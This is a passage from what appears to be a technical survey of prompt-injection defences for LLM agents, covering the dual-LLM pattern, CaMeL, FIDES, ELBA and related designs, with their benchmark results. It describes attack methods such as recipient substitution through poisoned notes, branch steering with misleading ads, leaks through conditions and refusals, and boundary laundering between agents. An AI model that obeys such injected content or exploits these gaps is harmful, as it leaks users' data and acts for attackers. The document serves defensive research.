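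Users can still tire of reviewing an agent's actions in longer tasks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

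Vendors are responding by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic introduced an auto mode in its coding agent Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue, and it has since become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison notes on his blog. In auto mode, a model reviews actions and handles many of them without asking the user. This may well be safer than relying on a person who clicks "yes" to everything, but it replaces human approval with another model that can make mistakes.

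An assistant that answers customers' emails overnight from their account records must read strangers' text, use private data and send messages, with nobody awake to approve the replies. Meta acknowledges that such background work fits the Rule of Two badly, and hopes that automated oversight will eventually replace human approval. David C is less willing to wait, recalling that developers built databases into many websites before they had dealt with SQL injection, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Answering customers' emails overnight may be one of the tasks he considers a poor fit for an LLM.

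## A planner that never reads the content and a reader that cannot act

Supporters of a fourth approach argue that a single task, such as answering customers' emails overnight, can safely use both external content and private data. They think the danger comes from letting the same model read a stranger's text and choose the next action. If one model chooses the actions without seeing the text, and another reads the text but has no tools, an injected instruction reaches only the model that cannot carry it out.

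A developer can then assume that the reading model obeys every injection and still let the agent use private data and send messages in the same task. A person also doesn't have to approve every message, though Meta's Rule of Two would require that if there were no other reliable check.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reviews a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The paper describes six agent designs that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one of the simpler designs, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email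 but cannot change the recipient.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between a "privileged" model, here called the planner, and a "quarantined" model, here called the reader. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them and runs the tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

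1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1, and the planner learns only that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends this to the reader.
4. The reader writes a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
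5. The planner asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller inserts the text.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the reader may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything. It may also repeat the order in its summary, so everything the reader writes counts as external content, and the planner must not see it either.

Willison lets the planner see the reader's output in only one case. If the reader has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. The answer can still be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction.

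The pattern does not protect a user who trusts the summary too much. A reader influenced by an attacker could write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a website. Willison also worried about complexity, because a single new feature that passes raw text to the planner would undo the protection. He called his own proposal "pretty bad", though he knew of nothing better for an assistant with access to private data.

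### Sending Bob a document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

The planner can work out the steps from the request alone. The assistant must find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. But the planner is not allowed to read the notes, so it leaves both extractions to the reader. If an attacker has put text in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores that address as a variable, and the planner, which sees only the variable's name, sends the document to the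 attacker.

The assistant has taken the steps the user wanted, in the right order, and has still leaked the document. Capabilities failed to stop the same kind of indirect influence in the examples of Rajani and colleagues, where privileged code copied a value that an attacker controlled.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that help explain the failure. An agent has control-flow integrity if the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if hostile content also cannot manipulate the values those actions use or the answers that determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. The dual-LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity, so an attacker can still make the agent use a wrong address. The attacker can also use "branch steering", which deceives the reader so that the agent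 takes an unwanted branch of a valid plan.

### How CaMeL handles the request

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It keeps the planner and the reader but has the planner write its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the Python programming language. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
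address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The designers call these tags capabilities. Unlike the unforgeable tokens in Hardy's design, the tags only describe a value, and a separate policy decides what the agent may do with it.

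1. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
2. The reader extracts the document's name and the address. Both values inherit the tags of the notes, because the reader derived them from the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. The tags show that the recipient's address came from the notes and not from the user. If the address is on the user's list of trusted addresses, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve it.

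An attacker who substitutes an unknown address therefore fails at the last step unless the user approves the email. The attacker could also change the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file. A policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the document would stop this only if Bob isn't allowed to read that file. If Bob's real address is missing from the trusted list, the user has to approve an ordinary email.

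This design can also keep private data from the company that hosts the planner, because the planner receives only the user's request. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He liked that it did not add another model to detect attacks, but was less happy that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. He wrote that he still had trouble thinking through such policies after two decades of work on application security. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this limitation and the risk of approval fatigue.

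### CaMeL on AgentDojo

The CaMeL paper says that its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks. But CaMeL's policies also block some of the benchmark's ordinary tasks. To measure how many, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) later ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 user tasks, without any attacks.

| Simulated setting | Tasks | Completed by CaMeL |
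|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 28 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 9 |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 6 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 |
| All | 97 | 49 |

Some failures came from the planner rather than the policies. In 22 of the 97 tasks, its program did not do what the user had asked, and Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger model to do better on these.

Stronger models have not helped much in the two settings where CaMeL did worst. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL on the Slack tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks with its policies on, and 13 to 17 with them off. In the banking setting, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models (37.5%, the same share as in the table). The policies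 seem to set the limit in these settings, since even a stronger planner cannot complete a task that they forbid.

Garby and colleagues also estimated how much protection each part of the design provides. They sorted the 144 banking combinations of a user task and an attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or file access that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed, so the protection had to come from checks on the values.

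Running MiMo-v2.5 with the policies off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs in this second group, and with the policies on it blocked every attack. On this benchmark, the policies stopped a handful of additional attacks but prevented about half of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. This result understates the policies' value, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and current models resist most of them. In the Slack tests, every model resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack with the policies off.

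### Labels and information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that long predates language models. As Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it, software labels each piece of data the agent takes in, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

A label usually has two parts. The integrity part records whether a value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part records who may read it. When an agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is untrusted, and only people who may read both values may read the result.

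Labels can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send its reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

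The rule is also blunt. Even a reply to Marco about lunch would have the same label, because the software cannot detect which parts of the context the model has used. As an agent reads more, its labels become stricter and block more of its work, a problem known as label creep.

### FIDES and step-by-step planning

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one action, receives the result and then chooses the next. To keep restrictive labels away from the planner, FIDES checks the label on each part of a result before the planner sees it. If a part would make the label on the planner's context stricter, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for instance, the planner may see the amounts and dates but not the subject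 lines, which outsiders can write.

The planner can send a question about a hidden value to a reader that has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The planner can also inspect a variable directly, but its context then takes on that variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

FIDES reduces the risk of inspection by restricting the form of the reader's answer. Suppose a user wants the agent to check the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

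1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES hides the contents of the emails.
2. The planner asks the reader whether there is a meeting request and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the planner asks the reader to extract the details in the format that the calendar tool expects. These stay in a variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

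The label on the answer also records the answer's type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. A yes or no cannot carry a new instruction to the planner, but an attacker can still make the answer false and so put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

FIDES enforces two main policies. A consequential action may run only if the planner's choice of tool and all the values in the call are trusted:

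ℓ_tool ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any readers)

Here ℓ_tool is the label on the choice of tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the values, and ⊔ combines labels by the strictest-wins rule. Under the other policy, which concerns leaks, the call may run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read a value and R is the set who would receive it.

Developers can apply the integrity policy to some values and not others. For an email tool, they might require a trusted recipient but allow the message to contain a summary of untrusted text. In the Bob example, FIDES, like CaMeL, would then refuse to send the document to an address from untrusted notes.

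Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An ordinary agent without policies carried out 152 injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies off and none with them on. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every route the attacks took. A company would have to identify the routes into its own system itself.

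The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel booking | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding restricted values recovered part of the performance that the ordinary agent lost under the policies, except in the travel setting. There, the policies allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Across all four settings, FIDES beat the ordinary agent under the policies by an average of 16 percentage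 points using o1 and 8 using GPT-4o. Models have improved a lot since o1, so they probably handle variables better now, but some of the remaining failures are refusals that the policies require.

### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the planner plans | Once, before the agent reads any content | One action at a time, after each result |
| What the planner sees | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | The request, results that do not tighten its label, variable names, and anything it inspects |
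| What the policy checks | The sources and readers of the values in a call | The labels on those values and on the choice of tool |
| Formal guarantee | No proof that covers its plans | Proof of a limited form of secrecy for one agent loop |

CaMeL's planner has to plan for every outcome in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that the average plan on AgentDojo had 52 lines of code, about five tool calls and about four branches. FIDES's planner can react to a result it didn't expect, provided the result is trusted or the planner can safely inspect it. Neither design works well when the steps are in untrusted content, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file.

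The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of steps on that data. The agent has explicit secrecy if, for every sequence it can take,

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means "looks the same to the outsider". The same steps therefore never copy a secret into a place the outsider can see.

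The definition does not cover what the agent's choice of those steps reveals. In the meeting example, anyone who can see the new calendar event learns that one of the emails requested a meeting. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something private. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input, which real models usually do not.

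CaMeL has no comparable proof, and the CaMeL paper describes formalising the system as an important direction for further work. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and a program changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never connects the variable to the balance, even though the variable's value now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL can also retry after its policy blocks a plan, and the retry code is outside the part that tracks information. Each block can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

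These gaps matter more for CaMeL's claim to strong guarantees than for everyday attacks. The planner writes its program before hostile text can reach it, so an attacker would have to find a user whose request already produces a program with one of these gaps. But that may not be enough reassurance for an operator with valuable secrets and many users.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's plan exists before the agent acts, so software can examine it as a whole. CaMeL itself checks policies one call at a time while the plan runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only after running all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the first tool call.

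CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every path it could take, recording at each point which tools the agent has called and which values came from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, then compares the map with rules written in temporal logic. One rule for direct messages is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "at every point on every path". Whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient must therefore be trusted.

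Nikolaou and colleagues try this rule on a plan much like the one for Bob's document. The plan reads messages from a channel, has the reader extract Bob's address and sends him a message. The model checker finds that an untrusted value reaches the recipient field and returns the path that leads there. CaMeLoT explains the path in plain language and prompts the planner for a new plan. The new plan could, for example, look up Bob's address in the user's contacts, if the agent has a tool for that.

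CaMeLoT's check before a plan runs cannot replace CaMeL's checks during the run. It fully covered 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, but some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, become known only while the plan runs. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it treats any doubtful value as untrusted and allows for loops that may never happen. In a test on 97 tasks, the plan did not fail under both systems in 75, and the two systems reached different results on 16 of those, usually because CaMeL blocked a plan for a reason that emerged only at run time.

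CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of events, which CaMeL's policies do not naturally express. In a simulated security office, an agent could disconnect a computer from the network only after someone had approved it, and had to resolve or escalate every ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans that each broke one such rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what the extension adds, not how often CaMeL would fail in practice. A rule requiring approval before any payment might have helped in the invoice example of Surapani and colleagues.

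### A reader that keeps its tools

A reader without tools can work only with the text it receives. If a web page refers to a second page, the reader cannot open that second page, and a planner that has not seen the reference may not request it. Zhou and colleagues argue that labels make this restriction unnecessary, because the software can refuse individual dangerous calls instead of taking away every tool.

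In language-based agent control, the developer and the agent write their programs in the same strict programming language. Zhou and colleagues' version, ELBA, uses Haskell, in which a program's type specifies what kinds of outside effect it may have, such as writing to a file. ELBA checks the type of every program the agent writes and rejects any that could have an effect the developer has not allowed. An existing Haskell library, LIO, handles the labels while the program runs.

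Suppose the agent needs to write a direct message based on untrusted text. It starts a second agent inside a sealed block. The second agent can read and call tools, and its label becomes stricter as it does so. LIO rejects any call that the label no longer permits. When the second agent finishes, its message leaves the block as a sealed value, which the first agent can pass to the messaging tool without reading it. The tool checks the recipient and the label on the message. The dual-LLM pattern is a special case of this design in which the second agent has no tools.

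ELBA's policies for AgentDojo follow the rule from Willison and Bista's discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the source it reads. Its labels also track confidentiality, so ELBA can refuse a web request from an agent that has already seen sensitive data.

With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. The sample is small, but ELBA's lead was clearer under attack. When the researchers combined each task with five direct injections, the 95% confidence interval for ELBA's advantage excluded zero for all four models. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

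No ordinary AgentDojo attack succeeded against either system, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a reader that always obeys injections. They changed ELBA so that when a second agent received an injection, it saw only the attacker's text and treated it as its instructions. Over 735 runs for each model, between 114 and 310 injections succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. This is much better evidence that the labels work than the ordinary benchmark results, because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections. However, the agents completed fewer than half of the users' tasks in these runs with policies on, compared with 67% to 76% with policies off.

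### Adoption in products

Microsoft has gone furthest in offering these designs to developers. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Once developers switch it on, FIDES by default hides untrusted tool results from the main model and sends them to a reader without tools when the agent needs to process them.

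In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker files a report that tells the agent to publish a secret file. If the developer lets the main model read the report and the model obeys, the agent can still open the file. But the file's private label then applies to the whole context, and the tool for posting public comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it.

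This protection depends on developers labelling their data. If they forget to label a tool's results, the framework treats those results as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version of label checking in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It has built-in policies for some of the tools in GitHub's MCP server, but not yet for the rest or for other servers. The GitHub server can now label the material it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository and trusted if it comes from a private one. These labels would stop the leak Willison described, in which private code escaped through a public issue. The "trusted" label is only approximate, because a private repository can contain text copied from outside. Microsoft has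 also released an open-source gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them.

Google has borrowed from this idea in Chrome without adopting the full design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" inspired partly by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. The critic is now part of Chrome's auto browse feature, according to Google Cloud. Chrome's planner still reads web pages and proposes actions based on them, but the critic, a separate model, sees only a description of each proposed action and rejects those that do not serve the user's goal.

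In Chrome, therefore, the model that chooses the actions is exposed to hostile text, and the isolated model, the critic, can only approve or reject those actions. The critic is harder to attack than a model that reads the page, but it still relies on a model's judgement. Chrome also applies fixed rules. One of them restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, so that the agent cannot put private data in an address it has made up.

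## Whether separation holds when a task needs both kinds of data

An assistant that answers customers' emails needs external content and private data in the same task. Separating the planner from the reader is meant to make this safe, but how well it works depends on what the email contributes. The email may supply a value, such as an order number. It may determine which of several already planned steps the assistant takes, such as sending a tracking link or a returns form. Or it may contain the steps themselves, as when a business customer attaches a list of changes to make to its account.

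The protection weakens as the email determines more of the task. If the email only supplies a value, software can check it before the assistant uses it. If the email selects a planned step, an attacker can influence the selection but cannot add a step. If the email states the steps, a planner that isn't allowed to read it lacks the information it needs to plan.

### Content that supplies a value

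Separation guarantees that a hostile value cannot add a tool call to the plan, but not that the value is correct or that the reader has kept private data out of it. When the user asked the assistant to send Bob a document, the danger was a wrong address. Dongol studies the other danger, that the value itself carries private data to an outsider.

Dongol's example is a small dual-LLM agent that reads Alice's private notes and an email from an outsider. The agent asks the reader for a reply based on both and sends it to the outsider. An honest reader's reply would depend only on the email, but a reader under attack may write anything, using everything it has received. Dongol judges the agent by relative security, so it fails if it leaks something that an agent with an honest reader would not.

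| Version of the agent | What happens under attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | The reader copies the notes into the reply, and the plan sends it | Leaks |
| Tags | The monitor refuses to send any reply | Secure, but blocks honest replies too |
| Tags, and the outsider can see the contents of refused requests | The refused reply reveals the notes | Leaks |
| Tags, and the plan branches on the reader's answer | The outsider learns something from which message arrives | Leaks |

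The tags work as in CaMeL, so every reply inherits the notes' private tag and the monitor refuses it. Dongol proved that this version is secure however the reader behaves, but only because no message ever reaches the outsider. The notes can still leak if the outsider sees refused messages, but showing the outsider only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

The tag records everything the reader received, whether or not the reader used it. A plan that gave the reader only the email would produce a public reply, but that reply could not draw on the notes. A customer who asks about an order wants an answer from the company's records, so even with the planner separated from the reader, somebody has to decide which private facts may go to which customer.

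A value can also cause harm without any injection. If a customer gives someone else's order number, the reader may extract it correctly and the assistant may then describe a stranger's order. To prevent this, the system must check on each call that the order belongs to the sender. Meta's support assistant lacked such a check.

### Content that decides between planned branches

Suppose the assistant uses the email only to choose between two replies that the planner wrote in advance. An attacker cannot make it send a different reply, but the choice can still be wrong, and it can reveal private information.

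The last row of the table shows such a leak. The plan queries the reader and sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the tag check. A hostile email can make the reader's answer depend on the notes, and the outsider then learns something about the notes from the number. A real assistant could leak the same information through its choice between two stock replies.

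One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but an outsider can usually send more messages. Together, *k* answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possible secrets, so twenty could identify a six-digit number.

CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap. In the normal mode, which Dongol modelled, a value takes its tags from the data used to compute it. In strict mode, it also takes tags from the conditions that control it. If the program sends a message only when the notes contain a certain fact, strict mode would therefore treat the message as private, even if its text were a public constant. Dongol leaves modelling strict mode to future work.

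Leaks through a program's conditions are hard to track. In the bank-balance example from Garby and colleagues, the program leaked the secret by skipping a change, so CaMeL had nothing to tag. The example adapts a classic information-flow problem that long predates language models.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues propose the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A program can copy a conversation for a side task and then discard the copy, or clear a conversation and start again. Developers can therefore build a planner and a reader from ordinary commands, whereas CaMeL and FIDES fix the division between them in their architecture.

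One example shows how the language handles a branch not taken. A program tells a model that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, it asks the model for *x*.

The LLMbda interpreter stops the program when it tries to write to a public conversation under a secret condition. Relabelling the whole conversation as secret in response to the second message would still leak information. When the secret is false, the program never sends that message, so the conversation would stay public and its answer would reveal that the secret was false.

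An observer may notice that the program has stopped, so the language's security guarantee has to allow for that. It also has to compare probabilities, because models give varying answers. Take two runs that differ only in data the observer may not read, and let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees at the end. Each may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the program does not finish. Garby and colleagues prove that a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν for every outcome. It follows that

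Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions and div is the probability of not finishing. If both runs always finish, the observer sees exactly the same distribution whatever the secret is. If each fails to finish 10% of the time, the distributions can differ by at most 0.1. A policy that often stops the agent therefore also weakens this bound.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proof. The same labels can track trust, so that untrusted content affects only results labelled untrusted. If a policy requires a trusted decision before a payment, an untrusted email cannot determine whether the agent pays.

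Many useful agents need to make such decisions. The language therefore has an "endorse" command, which lets a developer declare that the program may treat an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that the secrecy guarantee still holds when this command is used. An endorsed value may still be false, but the command shows reviewers where the agent relies on untrusted data.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. This suggests that an agent can enforce labels and still avoid CaMeL's loss of about half its banking tasks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. The proof guarantees that the interpreter enforces the labels, but an attack can still succeed if the policy allows the action it attempts.

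### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Label policies work best when an action has a clear meaning. Software can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a point on a screen might log in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is there.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues apply CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after each action before choosing the next, which an isolated planner may not do. In their version, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner instead writes a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. Each part of the program follows the same pattern:

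1. Observe: the reader, a model that can interpret images, describes the current screen.
2. Verify: a model without tools compares the description with a condition the planner predicted, such as whether the browser is showing a login page.
3. Act: the interpreter follows the branch for that result, which may click at coordinates the reader supplied.

The planner never receives the screen contents or the reader's answers, so its plans must cover slow-loading pages, missing buttons and programs that are already open. The table gives the average size of these plans.

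| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on computer tasks, without NOVA | CaMeL-NOVA on computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a plan are fallbacks that go unused in any given run, but they help the agent complete many more tasks. On the same 60 tasks, with up to three attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 and the version without NOVA completed 11.

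The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection in a single attempt of at most 15 steps. With the same model as its reader, CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. A user who cannot tell which attempt succeeded can expect a rate closer to 28%.

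The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, also comes from comparing several attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one by UI-TARS alone. On first attempts, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 of 339 tasks, while UI-TARS alone completed 60.

The planner seems to matter more than the reader. With three very different readers, CaMeL-NOVA completed 39, 40 and 41 of 60 tasks within five attempts. Most of the planners tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

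The experiment weakens one objection to separation, that an agent must see each result before it can choose the next step. For a fair number of tasks, a planner can foresee enough of the possible results to plan branches for them in advance. Content that seems to dictate the agent's next step then only selects one of those branches.

### Branch steering and redundant checks

Each extra branch in a plan gives an attacker another outcome to aim for. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering with misleading advertisements on legitimate web pages. The ads caused the reader to misdescribe the screen, and the agent then took a branch of its own plan that the attacker preferred. CaMeL-NOVA's isolation held, because the planner had read none of the page content and the agent took only planned steps.

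The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. This assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because most browsing plans include the same routine steps, and the guidance that makes CaMeL-NOVA's plans more reliable also makes them more similar.

The researchers then tested two redundant checks. The first compared the reader's answer with the page's underlying structure, and it flagged 6 of 10 attacks and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second added another model that examined the screenshot independently, and it flagged 5 of 10 attacks with false alarms on 3 of 17 tasks. The second check faced a more advanced attack, so its lower score does not mean the extra model made detection worse. With only ten attacks per check, the true detection rates could be much higher or lower. A different attack, which altered the image itself,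 got past even the strictest setting.

The checks are therefore classifiers with the usual weaknesses. Leaving an action out of the plan gives firmer protection, because a false answer cannot trigger a payment if no branch makes one. Foerster and colleagues point out that one false answer to a routine question is easier to produce than the several coordinated ones that redirecting a transfer might take.

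Few users would carefully check a 213-line plan with 40 branches before it runs, given how often volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved much simpler unsafe requests.

### Content that states the steps

When a task's steps are stated in a document, a planner that never reads external content cannot adapt its plan to them, however capable it is. It has only the user's request and the tool descriptions to work from. Suppose a user tells the agent to carry out the instructions in a document. Different documents call for different actions, and the planner cannot write a suitable plan for each without reading them. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of strict separation. It affects FIDES as well as CaMeL, because FIDES also hides untrusted results from its planner.

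The planner could try to prepare for every possible document, but ten tools and five steps give 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, not counting different values. It could instead write a short loop that queries the reader for the next tool the document calls for, runs that tool and repeats.

Every call would then be a branch of the original plan, so the agent would still formally have control-flow integrity. But whoever wrote the document could make the agent use any tool in any order, which separation was meant to prevent. Control-flow integrity therefore gives less protection the more branches the plan allows.

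Few users hand over control so completely, but many tasks turn out to need a step that nobody foresaw. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied CaMeL in multi-agent systems. Most failures on harmless tasks occurred because an agent committed to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent could have added the missing step. In other failures, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program that requested the data continued because its planner had not accounted for the substitution.

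Developers can sometimes limit what the document controls. In Siu and colleagues' recipe example, the plan could already include setting the oven, so the web page would supply only the temperature. The agent loses some flexibility, but software can check that the temperature is reasonable.

If the document must choose the actions, someone other than its author has to decide how much authority to give it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, treat such actions as authorised if the user has explicitly delegated trust to the document, but only within the scope of that delegation. ELBA's reading agents fit this approach because they may act on what they read, but the software refuses calls that their labels forbid. Qu and colleagues warn that relaxing separation to complete more tasks also brings back the risk that an agent mistakes a stranger's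 instructions for its user's.

The best way to handle the business customer's emailed list of account changes may be for the company to ask the customer to log in and let the assistant act with that customer's permissions. The list would then be a user's request instead of external content, and a mistaken or malicious list could affect only the customer's own account.

### When one agent instructs another

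Separation is harder to maintain when agents delegate work, because one agent's data can become another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent uses one agent to query a database and another to send messages. All three agents ran CaMeL, without extra policies on values. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and an attacker had placed hostile text in the database.

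The first two agents followed their plans, since neither planner saw the text. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

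They also prove that the problem applies to any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a request to another tool or agent.

- If the agent with the untrusted tool has an agent below it, some user request will make it pass the data down inside an instruction.
- If it has only an agent above it, it can return the data. Some user request will then make the agent above call it again, with an instruction based on the result.

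In both cases, untrusted data shapes an agent's plan. The proof shows that such requests exist, not that they are common.

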